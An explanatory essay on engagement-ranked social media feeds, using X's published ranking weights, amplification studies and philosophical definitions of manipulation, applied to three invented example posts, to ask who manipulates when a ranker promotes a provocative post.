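# Who manipulates when a recommender system amplifies posts made by people

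## Ranked feeds, the people who post to them, and three example posts

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a very large stock to show a particular person. Online shops use them to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. On social media, the items are mostly other people's posts, and the system fills the feed, the scrolling list that appears when someone opens the app. The most important component here is the ranker, which scores posts to determine which ones each user sees and in what order. The platform is the company that builds the ranker, sets its objective and runs the service. Creators are the people who make the posts, whether paid or not, and users are the people who see them, though most people on a social network are both at different times.

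The simplest feed is chronological, with the newest post first. Platforms moved away from it for a commercial reason. Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that, in experiments comparing the two kinds of feed, users stay with the service longer and spend more time on it when software ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as watching, liking, replying and sharing. He adds that the posts that draw the most engagement are often poor ones, such as clickbait, scams and misleading headlines, and that platforms have found they keep even more users if they also predict quality and rank such posts lower. A ranker that uses only predicted engagement is therefore a simplification, though a useful one.

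### From the creator to the feed and back

X, formerly Twitter, currently offers the most detailed public view of a working ranker. It published rewritten code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 and added the working configuration on 13 August (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, in Russian). Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) stress in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, a study of an earlier release. If the published code is the code in use, X handles a post roughly as follows.

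When a creator publishes a post, it joins millions of others. Each time a user opens the feed, the software builds a new list for that user alone, though a refresh within three minutes may reuse the previous batch. It first gathers a few thousand candidate posts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. Some come from accounts the user follows. To find posts from strangers, a model compares a numerical summary of the user, including her recent activity, with similar summaries of posts and retrieves the close matches.

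Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts she has blocked. The rules are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts she follows, so a post that a spam classifier flags can stay visible to the creator's followers without reaching anyone new. To the creator, this looks like a sudden, unexplained loss of audience.

Next, a neural network predicts about sixty quantities for each remaining candidate, including how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its creator, mute or block the creator, or report the post, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) borrows a description of what such models compute: how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post. Past behaviour counts most in judging which users are similar.

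The ranker then combines the predictions into one number. If *p*₁ is the predicted probability of a like, *p*₂ that of a reply and so on, and each reaction has a weight *w*, the score is

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

In the August configuration, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Muting the creator has a weight of −58.8 and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will react that way, not the number of people who already have. X's developers added a note the next day to correct some readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a predicted report would barely affect the sum without a very large weight.

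*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the score's probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from its weights, which express the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. No amount of data about users can settle whether a reply should count for five likes or fifty, so someone at the company has to choose the number or a procedure for setting it. Outsiders often cannot see the chosen weights. In the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all thirty weights defaulted to zero, and the real values were set elsewhere.

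X then adjusts the summed scores. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it lowers the score of each additional post by the same creator so that one account can't fill the screen. It can also raise a post by a little-known creator to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to try it out. X keeps fifty posts, removes some in a final visibility check, and shows the user thirty-five.

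What she does with those thirty-five has effects beyond that evening. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, recommender and creators as a single system with feedback: the software determines what users see, users react, and the platform trains the next version of the model on their reactions. If the ranker never shows a post to some group of users, the platform collects no evidence about whether they would have liked it, and the gap can look like lack of interest. Creators also see the reactions, as counts of views, likes and replies. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators who watch these counts tend to drift towards the formats and topics that draw reactions. X has begun to test another kind of feedback, a page called "Under the Hood". Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes it as a download,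 open to people who post regularly, that lists any labels X has applied to their account or posts over the past month.

X's numbers are from one point in time, and platforms often adjust their weights. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted this after the first release of the code in 2023, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes in October 2026. The general design is much more stable, and other platforms use it too. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for social media in general in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with deductions for posts that are probably clickbait or low-quality news.

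### Three posts

Three invented posts will serve as test cases.

A pharmacist writes Post A after noticing that several customers take two common medicines that are dangerous together. She describes the danger in four plain sentences and links to the prescribing information. She has a few hundred followers and doesn't think about how many people will read the post.

Post B comes from a man whose account earns money per view. He says that nurses at an unnamed hospital are refusing to treat anyone over seventy, and asks whether readers are going to stand for it. He has not checked the story, and would post it whether it was true or false, because stories like it get a lot of views.

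Post C is by a teacher who sincerely believes her pupils are losing the ability to read a whole book. The body of the post fairly describes the classroom experience that supports her view, but the first line is "We are losing an entire generation." Two years ago she would have opened with something milder. Since then, she has learned from watching her statistics to open every post with alarm.

### A worked score

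Suppose all three posts are candidates for the same user's feed. The platform, like the posts, is fictional, and its ranker uses only three reactions, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a share and 20 for a reply. For post A, the ranker predicts a like with probability 0.08, a share with probability 0.01 and a reply with probability 0.004. The score is 1 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.004, or 0.26. The table gives the same calculation for the other two posts, then repeats it after the platform cuts the weight of a reply from 20 to 1.

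| Post | Like | Share | Reply | Score with reply weight 20 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pharmacist) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.184 |
| B (paid provocation) | 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| C (alarmed teacher) | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Under the first set of weights, the provocation ranks first, although this user is less likely to like it than either of the other posts. Replies account for 0.40 of its score of 0.55. Under the second set, the teacher's post ranks first, the pharmacist's second and the provocation last. The posts and the forecasts about the user are the same in both cases. If the feed has room for only one post, the platform's choice of weights decides which one she sees.

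With the other two weights fixed, post B ranks first when the reply weight is above 7 and falls behind the pharmacist's post when it is below about 1.9. Post C beats post A at any positive reply weight because its advantage in shares more than makes up for having slightly fewer likes. Alarm helps the teacher's post under every setting the platform is considering, which is presumably how she learned to use it.

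The example is designed to be sensitive to the weights, and a real change in them can have much less effect. X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 in its 2023 formula to 5 in August 2026. If the example uses those reply weights, along with X's weights of 0.5 for a like and 1 for a repost in place of a share, the order is B, C, A both before and after the cut. The reply weight would have to fall below about 2.3 to move the provocation down. Li and Gao found something similar on a larger scale when they rebuilt X's 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election and then swapped in the new weights. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean no change. The platform chooses the weights, and they can determine who sees what, but a given adjustment may not make a visible difference.

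Post B is also not typical of unreliable material. Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, since a reply takes more effort than a tap. Among posts with equal total engagement in their data, replies made up 33.0% of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for posts linking to reliable ones. A heavy weight on replies would therefore often work against unreliable posts. It helps Post B because the post is made to start an argument, and the formula does not separate angry replies from other replies.

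### The puzzle

Suppose the user opens the app at the end of the day and finds post B at the top. She spends twenty minutes arguing in the comments, then goes to bed angry and believing something that may well be false. It is natural to say that she has been manipulated, but this leaves open who manipulated her.

The man behind the account wrote the post, and the ranker showed it to her because it predicted she would reply. The three-reaction formula doesn't account for whether the post is true. The man published to anyone who might see it, without knowing that she exists or that this story would upset her more than most. The engineers set the reply weight at 20 for posts in general and may never have seen this one. The man and the engineers can each accurately say that others contributed to the effect. It is also not obvious how much of the effect to attribute to the ranker. Amplification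 is the reach a post gains from the ranker beyond what it would otherwise have had, so its size depends on the alternative chosen for comparison.

Manipulation gets a person to believe, feel or do something by working around her judgment or exploiting its weak points, though philosophers disagree about how to define it precisely. It differs from persuasion, which gives her reasons and leaves her to weigh them, and from coercion, which uses force or threats to take away her acceptable alternatives. Manipulation seems to describe what happened to this user, but it is less clear that it describes anything that any single party did.

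A feed may still manipulate users when the creator of a post does not. Suppose post A performs best among users who have spent the week reading frightening stories about medicines, so the ranker delivers it mostly to them, as the ninth such post in a row. The pharmacist meant well and every sentence is accurate, and the other eight posts may be accurate too. The user still ends up with a picture of danger that no creator intended. In post C, the creator's contribution is even harder to separate from the feed's. The teacher stands by the alarm in her first line, but she would not have written it that way if two years of ranked feeds had not rewarded her for it.

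## Measuring how much of a post's reach the ranking system caused

To put a number on amplification, researchers compare a post's reach under the ranker with its reach under a chosen alternative, the baseline:

amplification = (reach with the ranker ÷ reach under the baseline − 1) × 100%

At +100% the ranker doubled a post's reach, at −50% it halved it, and at 0% it made no difference.

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, list two common meanings of "amplification" besides comparison with a baseline: distributing a post at all, and a lack of user agency. They consider the term too ambiguous for use in law. Under the first meaning, a platform amplifies every post that anyone sees, even in a chronological feed. A lack of agency may be a fair complaint, but it concerns users' control over their feeds and doesn't measure a post's reach.

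### The same post against three baselines

Suppose a platform has a million users, each of whom looks at 50 posts a day. Creators publish 500,000 posts a day, so the average post gets 100 views. Each user follows accounts that together publish 250 posts a day, and has time to look at a fifth of them.

The pharmacist has 300 followers and publishes post A at seven in the evening, when many of them are looking at their phones. The man behind post B has 10,000 followers and publishes at four in the morning. With the ranker running, post A gets 120 views and post B gets 1,800.

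One baseline fills each feed with a random draw from everything on the platform, which would give both posts 100 views. Another draws at random from posts by the accounts each user follows, so that a fifth of a creator's followers see the post. A third baseline is the chronological feed of followed accounts, where views depend on when the post was made. Suppose that 150 of the pharmacist's followers would have seen her evening post, and only 500 of the man's would have scrolled back far enough to find his.

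| Baseline | Post A: baseline views | Post A: amplification | Post B: baseline views | Post B: amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all posts | 100 | +20% | 100 | +1,700% |
| Random draw from followed accounts | 60 | +100% | 2,000 | −10% |
| Chronological, followed accounts | 150 | −20% | 500 | +260% |

The ranker reduced the reach of the pharmacist's warning and increased the reach of the provocation compared with the chronological feed, but it did the opposite compared with a random draw from followed accounts. Only the baseline differs between rows, since the posts, users and ranker are the same.

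The choice of baseline depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A random draw from the whole platform ignores the poster's existing audience, so it attributes almost all of his popularity to the ranker. A random draw from followed accounts allows for the size of his audience and removes the effect of when he happened to post. Most studies use the chronological feed, which includes that effect, largely because platforms used to run it, several still offer it, and researchers can collect it and compare it with the ranked feed.

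Comparing X's ranked feed with posts from followed accounts also mixes two changes, because the ranker both reorders posts and draws them from a wider pool that includes strangers' posts. Suppose that 30 of post A's 120 views came from followers and 90 from strangers. Compared with a random draw, the ranker doubled the pharmacist's total reach but halved her reach among followers, from 60 views to 30. Reporting only the total would hide the loss among people who had chosen to hear from her.

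Views can also rise because a ranked feed keeps people scrolling longer, which gives every post more chances to be seen. Many studies therefore compare posts' shares of the feed instead of their view counts. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on US election day in November 2024. A language model, told to act as one of fourteen invented Americans, decided what each account liked and whom it followed. Every account browsed both the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

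Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, an average increase of 39%. Political posts increased by only 14%, but they started at 38% of the feed, so they account for more of the extra posts a user would notice. For accounts with left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in the ranked feed, while Morosini and colleagues found no significant difference for right-leaning ones. All the accounts were new and a model made the choices, so the effects may differ in size for people who have used X for years.

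Grouping posts by popularity makes the measurement harder to interpret. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, tweets from early 2023 with no likes had an amplification of about −88%. But the study counted likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so some of them may have had no likes because the ranker hid them.

### Comparisons on Twitter and X

Twitter's team and academics ran one of the largest tests, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes. The test involved about two million users and randomly assigned some to a chronological feed. The ranker favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though the team found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Later studies looked at the tone of posts and asked users about them.

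Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets the ranker had chosen for them. The researchers also retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. The study therefore measures immediate reactions to two selections made for the same person, not the effects of using either feed over time.

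Participants rated the ranked tweets as expressing more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average). The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for political tweets alone. Of the political tweets the ranker picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological set. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

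For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They slightly preferred the ranked selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological selection. This is some evidence against the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. The ranking seems to have shown participants political tweets that they would react to but, on average, wanted to see less of.

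When Milli and colleagues sorted the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but nearly all the fall in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers don't know whether the changes in feeling lasted.

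For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned American X users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants, 784 at the start and 599 at the end, also ran a browser extension that saved the first hundred posts in each of their two feeds. The table shows the average mix of posts in each feed. Account type and political leaning are separate classifications, so the rows overlap.

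| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

News fell by more than half, the largest change in the mix. When the researchers compared each person's two feeds directly, conservative posts rose by about 20% and liberal posts by about 3%.

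People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one also moved towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy priorities and views on current events. Their party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't measurably change. People who switched the other way showed no comparable shift.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the ranker followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following these accounts when they turn the ranker off. The two starting groups may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, since only about a quarter of participants used the chronological feed before the experiment.

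The new follows also affect measurement, because they make the usual baseline, the chronological feed, partly a product of earlier ranking. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranker than for people who had not. If the ranker leads a user to follow the man who made post B, his later posts will also appear in her chronological feed, and in the standard comparison they will count as her own choice.

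### What users contribute

Links to unreliable news sites can draw extra reactions even on a service that doesn't rank posts by engagement. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts with news links from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn, most of them from January 2024. They rated the outlets using the combined judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics, and compared posts by the same person, so differences in followings could not explain the result.

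On all seven platforms, a person's links to lower-quality outlets drew more likes and reshares on average than the same person's links to better ones. The gap between the worst and best outlets was roughly 7%, and it was particularly clear on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order.

The pattern evidently doesn't require an engagement ranker, but the comparison can't show whether X's ranker adds to it. X was the only platform with view counts. A person's lower-quality links got more views there than their higher-quality ones, but the association between lower quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between lower quality and engagement. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the ranker may limit the spread of lower-quality links, or that the people who reshare them have few followers.

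The 7% gap may not reflect a simple preference for bad information. Much of it comes from low engagement with a few large, reputable outlets, such as *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The study is also observational, and people may write livelier comments above links to rumour sites than above links to Reuters, which could explain some of the gap. Reliable news was also far more common and drew much more engagement in total.

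When researchers had automated accounts follow YouTube's recommendations, the accounts drifted towards partisan and conspiratorial videos. But records of real people's browsing suggested that recommendations were not the main route to those videos. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to show how both findings could be true.

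The simulation has 600 users and 600 items in five political topics, from far left to far right. Each of the two extreme topics has 75 items and appeals strongly to only a few users. The recommender offers each user twenty items based on the choices of the ten users whose past choices most resemble hers. In one version, she picks from those twenty at random, much as the automated accounts did. If she starts with a single far-right item, far-right items make up about 13% of her recommendations at first and about 17% by the twentieth step, so picking at random takes them well above their 12.5% share of the catalogue.

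In the other version, she picks items in proportion to their value to her, which economists call utility. The baseline is now what she would choose with no recommender and the whole catalogue open to her:

baseline share of a topic = value to her of all items in the topic ÷ value to her of all items in the catalogue

On average, users in this version never chose the extreme topics more often than the baseline predicts. This can happen even when the recommender pushes extreme items. Suppose far-right items account for 10% of the value a user finds in the catalogue. The recommender fills 15% of her list with them, but she picks them only 5% of the time because the other suggestions suit her better. The recommender has then amplified the far right in what it offered her, compared with the catalogue, but reduced it in what she consumed, compared with her own free choice.

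Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present this as proof that such an explanation is possible. They tried one set of parameters, and their simulated users' tastes never change. The simulation also fits services like YouTube, where a person can decline a video by not clicking on it, better than scrolling feeds, where she has usually read the first line of post B before she can decide to skip it. If the post is designed to provoke, that line may be enough to provoke her.

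### Reaching a finding about one post

Ranking and users' tastes interact, so it is hard to tell how much of an effect each caused. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian news and politics on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what users see and whether they retweet it. When they simulated a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts and audiences overlapped more, in every month. Simulated misinformation warnings and reminders to think about accuracy slightly narrowed attention and did not change the overlap. In the simulations, changing what people saw affected the structure of the debate more than changing how they responded. The model exaggerates how separate audiences are, partly because its users can't retweet an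 account they ignored the month before.

The ranker clearly increased the number of replies to post B, but there is no clear answer to what fraction of them it caused. It raised the post's views from 500, under the chronological baseline, to 1,800. If 2% of viewers reply, the post gets 36 replies with the ranker and 10 without it. If the users were calmer and only 1% replied, it would get 18 with the ranker and 5 without it. Of the 31 replies beyond those 5, the ranker alone accounts for 13, the users' temper alone accounts for 5, and the other 13 require both.

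Averages can also mislead about a particular post. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run their own feeds. They found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text from different people, where every post in a set was a candidate for the same feed at the same time. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top fifty and another didn't. When the feed had previously shown one account but not the other, the new account's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Most of the feeds' rules are hidden, and a feed that only admits accounts from an approved list would produce the same result. Even so, nobody can work out a post's reach from its text and a platform-wide average.

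A ranker affected what a person saw if, with the same posts on the platform, she would have seen something different under another feed. The comparisons by Milli and by Gauthier support the conclusion that this happened on Twitter and X, although they include the effect of the wider pool of posts and leave out any effect of ranking on what creators write. If a pattern appears without an engagement ranker, as it did on Mastodon, users' demand is enough to produce it. Replies are weaker evidence of demand than they seem, since people also reply to posts they would rather not have seen.

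Both conclusions can be true of post B. If the user doesn't follow the man, a chronological feed would have shown her his story only if someone she follows had reposted it, so she very likely wouldn't have seen it without the ranker. Her readiness to argue with strangers at bedtime also contributed.

That still doesn't make the ranker a manipulator. Suppose it shows post A to ninety strangers, and two of them take both medicines and ring their doctors. Neither would have seen the warning otherwise, so the ranker's causal contribution is as clear as it was with post B. But nobody manipulated them, because they received accurate information about a danger to themselves and acted on it. The formula for amplification uses only view counts, so it would give the same figure if the pharmacist had made the danger up. Showing manipulation requires evidence about how the influence worked on the person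 and why it took the form it did.

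## Testing whether the ranking system manipulates

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Some define it by the manipulator's intentions, and others by whether the target can tell what is happening to her or by how it affects her thinking. Two recent accounts, both written with software in mind, define it by why the influence takes the form it does. The choice of definition matters for post B, because the same ranker is a manipulator on some of these accounts and not on others.

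### Intentions

On the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake by believing something false, wanting something she has no good reason to want, or feeling something that doesn't suit the situation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a scammer who poses as a relative by text message and asks for money. The scammer manipulates his target because he wants her to hold a false belief. On Marcia Baron's account, a manipulator aims to get another person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, but he need not be trying to cause a mistake.

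Neither account fits software easily. The ranker in the worked example multiplies three forecasts by three weights and adds up the results. It has no wish for the user to be mistaken, and it makes little sense to call a sum reckless. If Noggle or Baron is right, the ranker is at most somebody's tool, and any manipulator must be among the people who built it or wrote the posts. (Whether a company, as distinct from its employees, can intend anything is itself disputed.)

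Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that accounts like Noggle's miss too much. Some web software tests two versions of a page on visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells more. Suppose the winning version makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription. Klenk says the site's owner may have acted manipulatively, even though he wanted a page that worked and didn't intend to trick anyone. Post B reached the top of the feed in a similar way. An engineer set a weight for replies and users replied to the post, but nobody at the platform decided to promote stories about nurses.

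A follower of Noggle could answer that the site owner's carelessness and his customers' losses are both grounds for complaint, without calling either "manipulation". That position is consistent, but a law against manipulation that required proof of intent to mislead would not cover a page or a feed that nobody designed to mislead.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They count an influence as covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to work out what was affecting her.

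This captures much of what people dislike about ranked feeds. A user sees the post at the top of her screen but not the prediction that put it there. But whether the ranker counts as manipulative then depends on what she knows. X has published its weights, and a user who has read them knows that a predicted reply counts for much more than a predicted like. She can work out why arguments keep appearing in her feed, and she may still join them.

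In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gives counterexamples of this kind. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's ranker favours posts that stir people up, and she knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. Using the app still leaves her more resentful of the media and the left. Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She recognizes exactly what is going on, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Both women seem to be targets of manipulation even though they can see it.

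One could object that something does stay hidden from Marianne, since she could know how a ranker works without noticing her own resentment as it builds. Klenk has another argument that doesn't depend on how people react to the examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether someone manipulates would then depend partly on whether his target catches him, when it should depend on what he does. The definition also makes it easy to respond by teaching users to be more alert and leaving the platform alone.

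Secrecy is a poor explanation of what makes a feed manipulative. If it were the explanation, a platform could stop manipulating its users by publishing its ranking weights clearly enough, even if every feed stayed exactly the same, which would be a strange result. Secrecy does make a manipulative feed harder to resist, and probably more effective.

### Effects on the user, and what explains them

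Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in a way that makes the person fall short of the ideals for them, usually to the person's disadvantage. This definition requires neither intention nor secrecy. The user who read post B believes an unchecked story and is furious with nurses who may not exist, so the influence on her seems to qualify. But a chronological feed would have affected her in the same way if the man had happened to post a minute before she opened the app, so a definition based only on the influence doesn't distinguish the ranked feed from the chronological one.

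In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) set out to repair this kind of account. In one of their cases, someone mistakes a patch of mud for a crack. The mud gives him a false belief, but nobody would say that it manipulated him. They describe another case in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of the argument. Daniel, three months sober, has recently left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly feels a strong longing to get drunk. The stranger's face has changed what Daniel wants without involving his judgment, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him either.

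Pepp and colleagues add what can be called the explanatory condition: a feature or behaviour that tends to get round people's rational decision-making manipulates them only if it is there partly because it has that tendency. On their account, the mud and the face don't meet this condition, because the stranger would look the same if Daniel had never touched a drink, and the mud would be where it is even if it fooled nobody.

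Software can meet the condition without anyone intending it. Pepp and colleagues imagine an Instagram engineer who builds a system to suggest videos and advertisements that people will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the system shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others find the videos repulsive but can't look away. The engineer foresaw none of this, but the system still manipulates, since it shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more of them than they would have chosen on reflection.

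We can use the worked example to apply the condition to post B. The ranker predicted a reply with probability 0.02, and the post came first with a score of 0.55. Suppose the story had been no more provoking than the pharmacist's warning, with a reply probability of 0.004 and the same chances of a like or a share. It would then have scored 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.23 and come last. This user therefore saw the post first because of its power to draw replies.

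The argument still has to show that the post gets its extra replies by provoking people, since a reply can come from careful thought as well as from a loss of temper. If provocation does bring the extra replies, the post ranks higher because of it, even though the ranker counts both kinds of reply alike. A sceptic could say that the ranker selects for replies and that provocation is merely how this post gets them, but the provocation would still be why the post ranks higher. Showing that people were provoked requires evidence about users. Milli and colleagues found the right sort of evidence on Twitter, where the ranker favoured political tweets that angered people and that they wanted to see less of. Their finding concerns averages, though, and can't establish why one person answered one post.

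### The indifference view

Klenk's own account needs less evidence about users. He first set it out in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020) and gave it a fuller statement in *(Online) Manipulation*. In his notation, M is the manipulator, S the target, *b* the behaviour M is after and *m* the method. M manipulates S if and only if both of these conditions hold:

(a) M aims to bring about *b* in S by means of *m* (where *b* can be a thought or a feeling as well as an action), and

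(b) M disregards whether *m* shows S any reasons there may be for *b*.

Clause (a) rules out accidents such as the stranger's face. Clause (b) concerns the choice of method and can be met whether or not good reasons exist. Klenk's examples include a school board that moves healthy food to a more tempting spot so that pupils will eat better. The pupils have good reasons to eat it, and the board may know them all, but it chose the new layout because the layout works. An advertising manager who makes a detergent look powerful on film also chooses his method because it works, and he would have used the same film even if it had revealed nothing to anyone. His customers, unlike the pupils, probably have no reason to prefer the product.

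In 2020 Klenk wrote "only if" in his definition, which makes its two clauses necessary for manipulation without making them sufficient, so a ranker might meet both and still not be manipulative. The later wording, "if and only if", makes them sufficient too, so any ranker that meets both counts as manipulative.

Neither clause requires M to succeed, so M can act manipulatively and fail. The definition also doesn't cover what it is to have been manipulated. Klenk treats that separately in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, arguing that manipulated behaviour is behaviour that an injustice explains. So showing that the ranker acts manipulatively towards this user doesn't establish that her twenty minutes of arguing were manipulated behaviour.

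"Aims" and "disregards" still sound like states of mind. Klenk first answered this worry by saying that software has states enough like intentions. He now appeals to functions instead, meaning what a thing is there to do. His example in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) is YouTube's "watch next" suggestions. Their function is to keep people watching, so their influence is no accident, and revealing reasons plays no part in explaining which video comes next. This version doesn't require anyone to intend anything. Clause (a) becomes a claim about what the method is for, and clause (b) becomes a claim about what is absent from the explanation of why it was chosen.

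This brings Klenk close to Pepp and colleagues, but a harmless case shows how they differ. Suppose a ranker shows someone a ten-second video of a dog missing a ball because she is likely to watch it to the end. The choice isn't explained by concern for her reasons, so it is manipulative under Klenk's definition. The explanatory condition covers only influence that tends to bypass her judgment, which the dog video probably doesn't do. Someone applying the indifference view can learn much of what they need from the ranker's objective. Applying the explanatory condition also requires studying the users, and a finding of manipulation is correspondingly more serious.

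The table shows whether each account classifies the ranker that put post B at the top as manipulative, and whether it classifies a chronological feed that put B there because it was the newest post the same way.

| Account | Ranker with a heavy reply weight | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to cause a mistake (Noggle) | No: software has no intentions | No |
| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | No, for the same reason | No |
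| Hidden influence | Only if it exploits a weakness and she couldn't easily find out | No: the order is plain to see |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill) | Yes, if the post distorts her beliefs or feelings | Yes, on the same condition |
| Explanatory condition | Yes, if the post ranks first because it provokes | No |
| Indifference view | Yes: the formula is after reactions and ignores reasons | No: the order is not after any reaction |

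### Klenk's argument about feeds

Klenk's 2020 case against "newsfeed curators", the software that arranges feeds, starts from a model by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman. They describe the software and the user as players in a repeated game. In each round, the software chooses an item, its position and its timing. The user's reaction determines the software's reward, and the software adjusts before its next move. Klenk reasons that if the reward depends on clicks, it is fair to say that the software aims at clicks. He then gives two arguments that such software disregards reasons.

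One argument is that the aim of maximizing a behaviour crowds out the aim of revealing reasons for it. Klenk supports this by observing that nobody can intend two incompatible things at once, such as leaving a room and staying in it. The comparison is too strong, because a post can both draw many replies and give excellent reasons. But a pure maximizer never accepts fewer expected replies for the sake of reasons. If the posts it promotes also give good reasons, that is either a coincidence or a means to more replies. So when a ranker's formula contains only predicted engagement, the formula is enough to establish the crowding out, without further evidence about the software.

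But many platforms also predict quality. Suppose the fictional platform adds a rating from 0 to 1 for how well a post supports what it claims, and the pharmacist's post scores 0.9, the provocation 0.1 and the teacher's post 0.5. If the rating has a weight of 0.1, the totals become 0.35, 0.56 and 0.47, and the provocation still comes first in an unchanged order. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.71, 0.60 and 0.67, and the user sees the pharmacist's warning first, partly because it is well supported. The platform could accurately say that its ranker "considers quality" in both cases, but the rating helps to explain what this user sees first only in the second.

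Klenk would ask why the platform added the rating. He discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails new customers to tell them that people who log an activity in their first week usually keep using it. The email gives customers a reason to log, but if the company chose it because it was the surest way to get them logging, Klenk thinks the company's aim is better described as "whatever makes the behaviour most likely". By the same standard, he considers software manipulative if it reveals reasons in order to win users' trust, because revealing reasons is not the final aim.

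That standard is so demanding that a newspaper would fail it if it checked its facts only because readers would otherwise cancel their subscriptions. The later, functional version of the account allows a more workable test. The quality rating's function inside the ranker is to favour well-supported posts, whatever the company hoped to gain by adding it. Klenk doesn't say how far back the explanation should go, but it seems reasonable to stop at the ranker's own objective when judging the ranker, and to consider the company's motives when judging the company.

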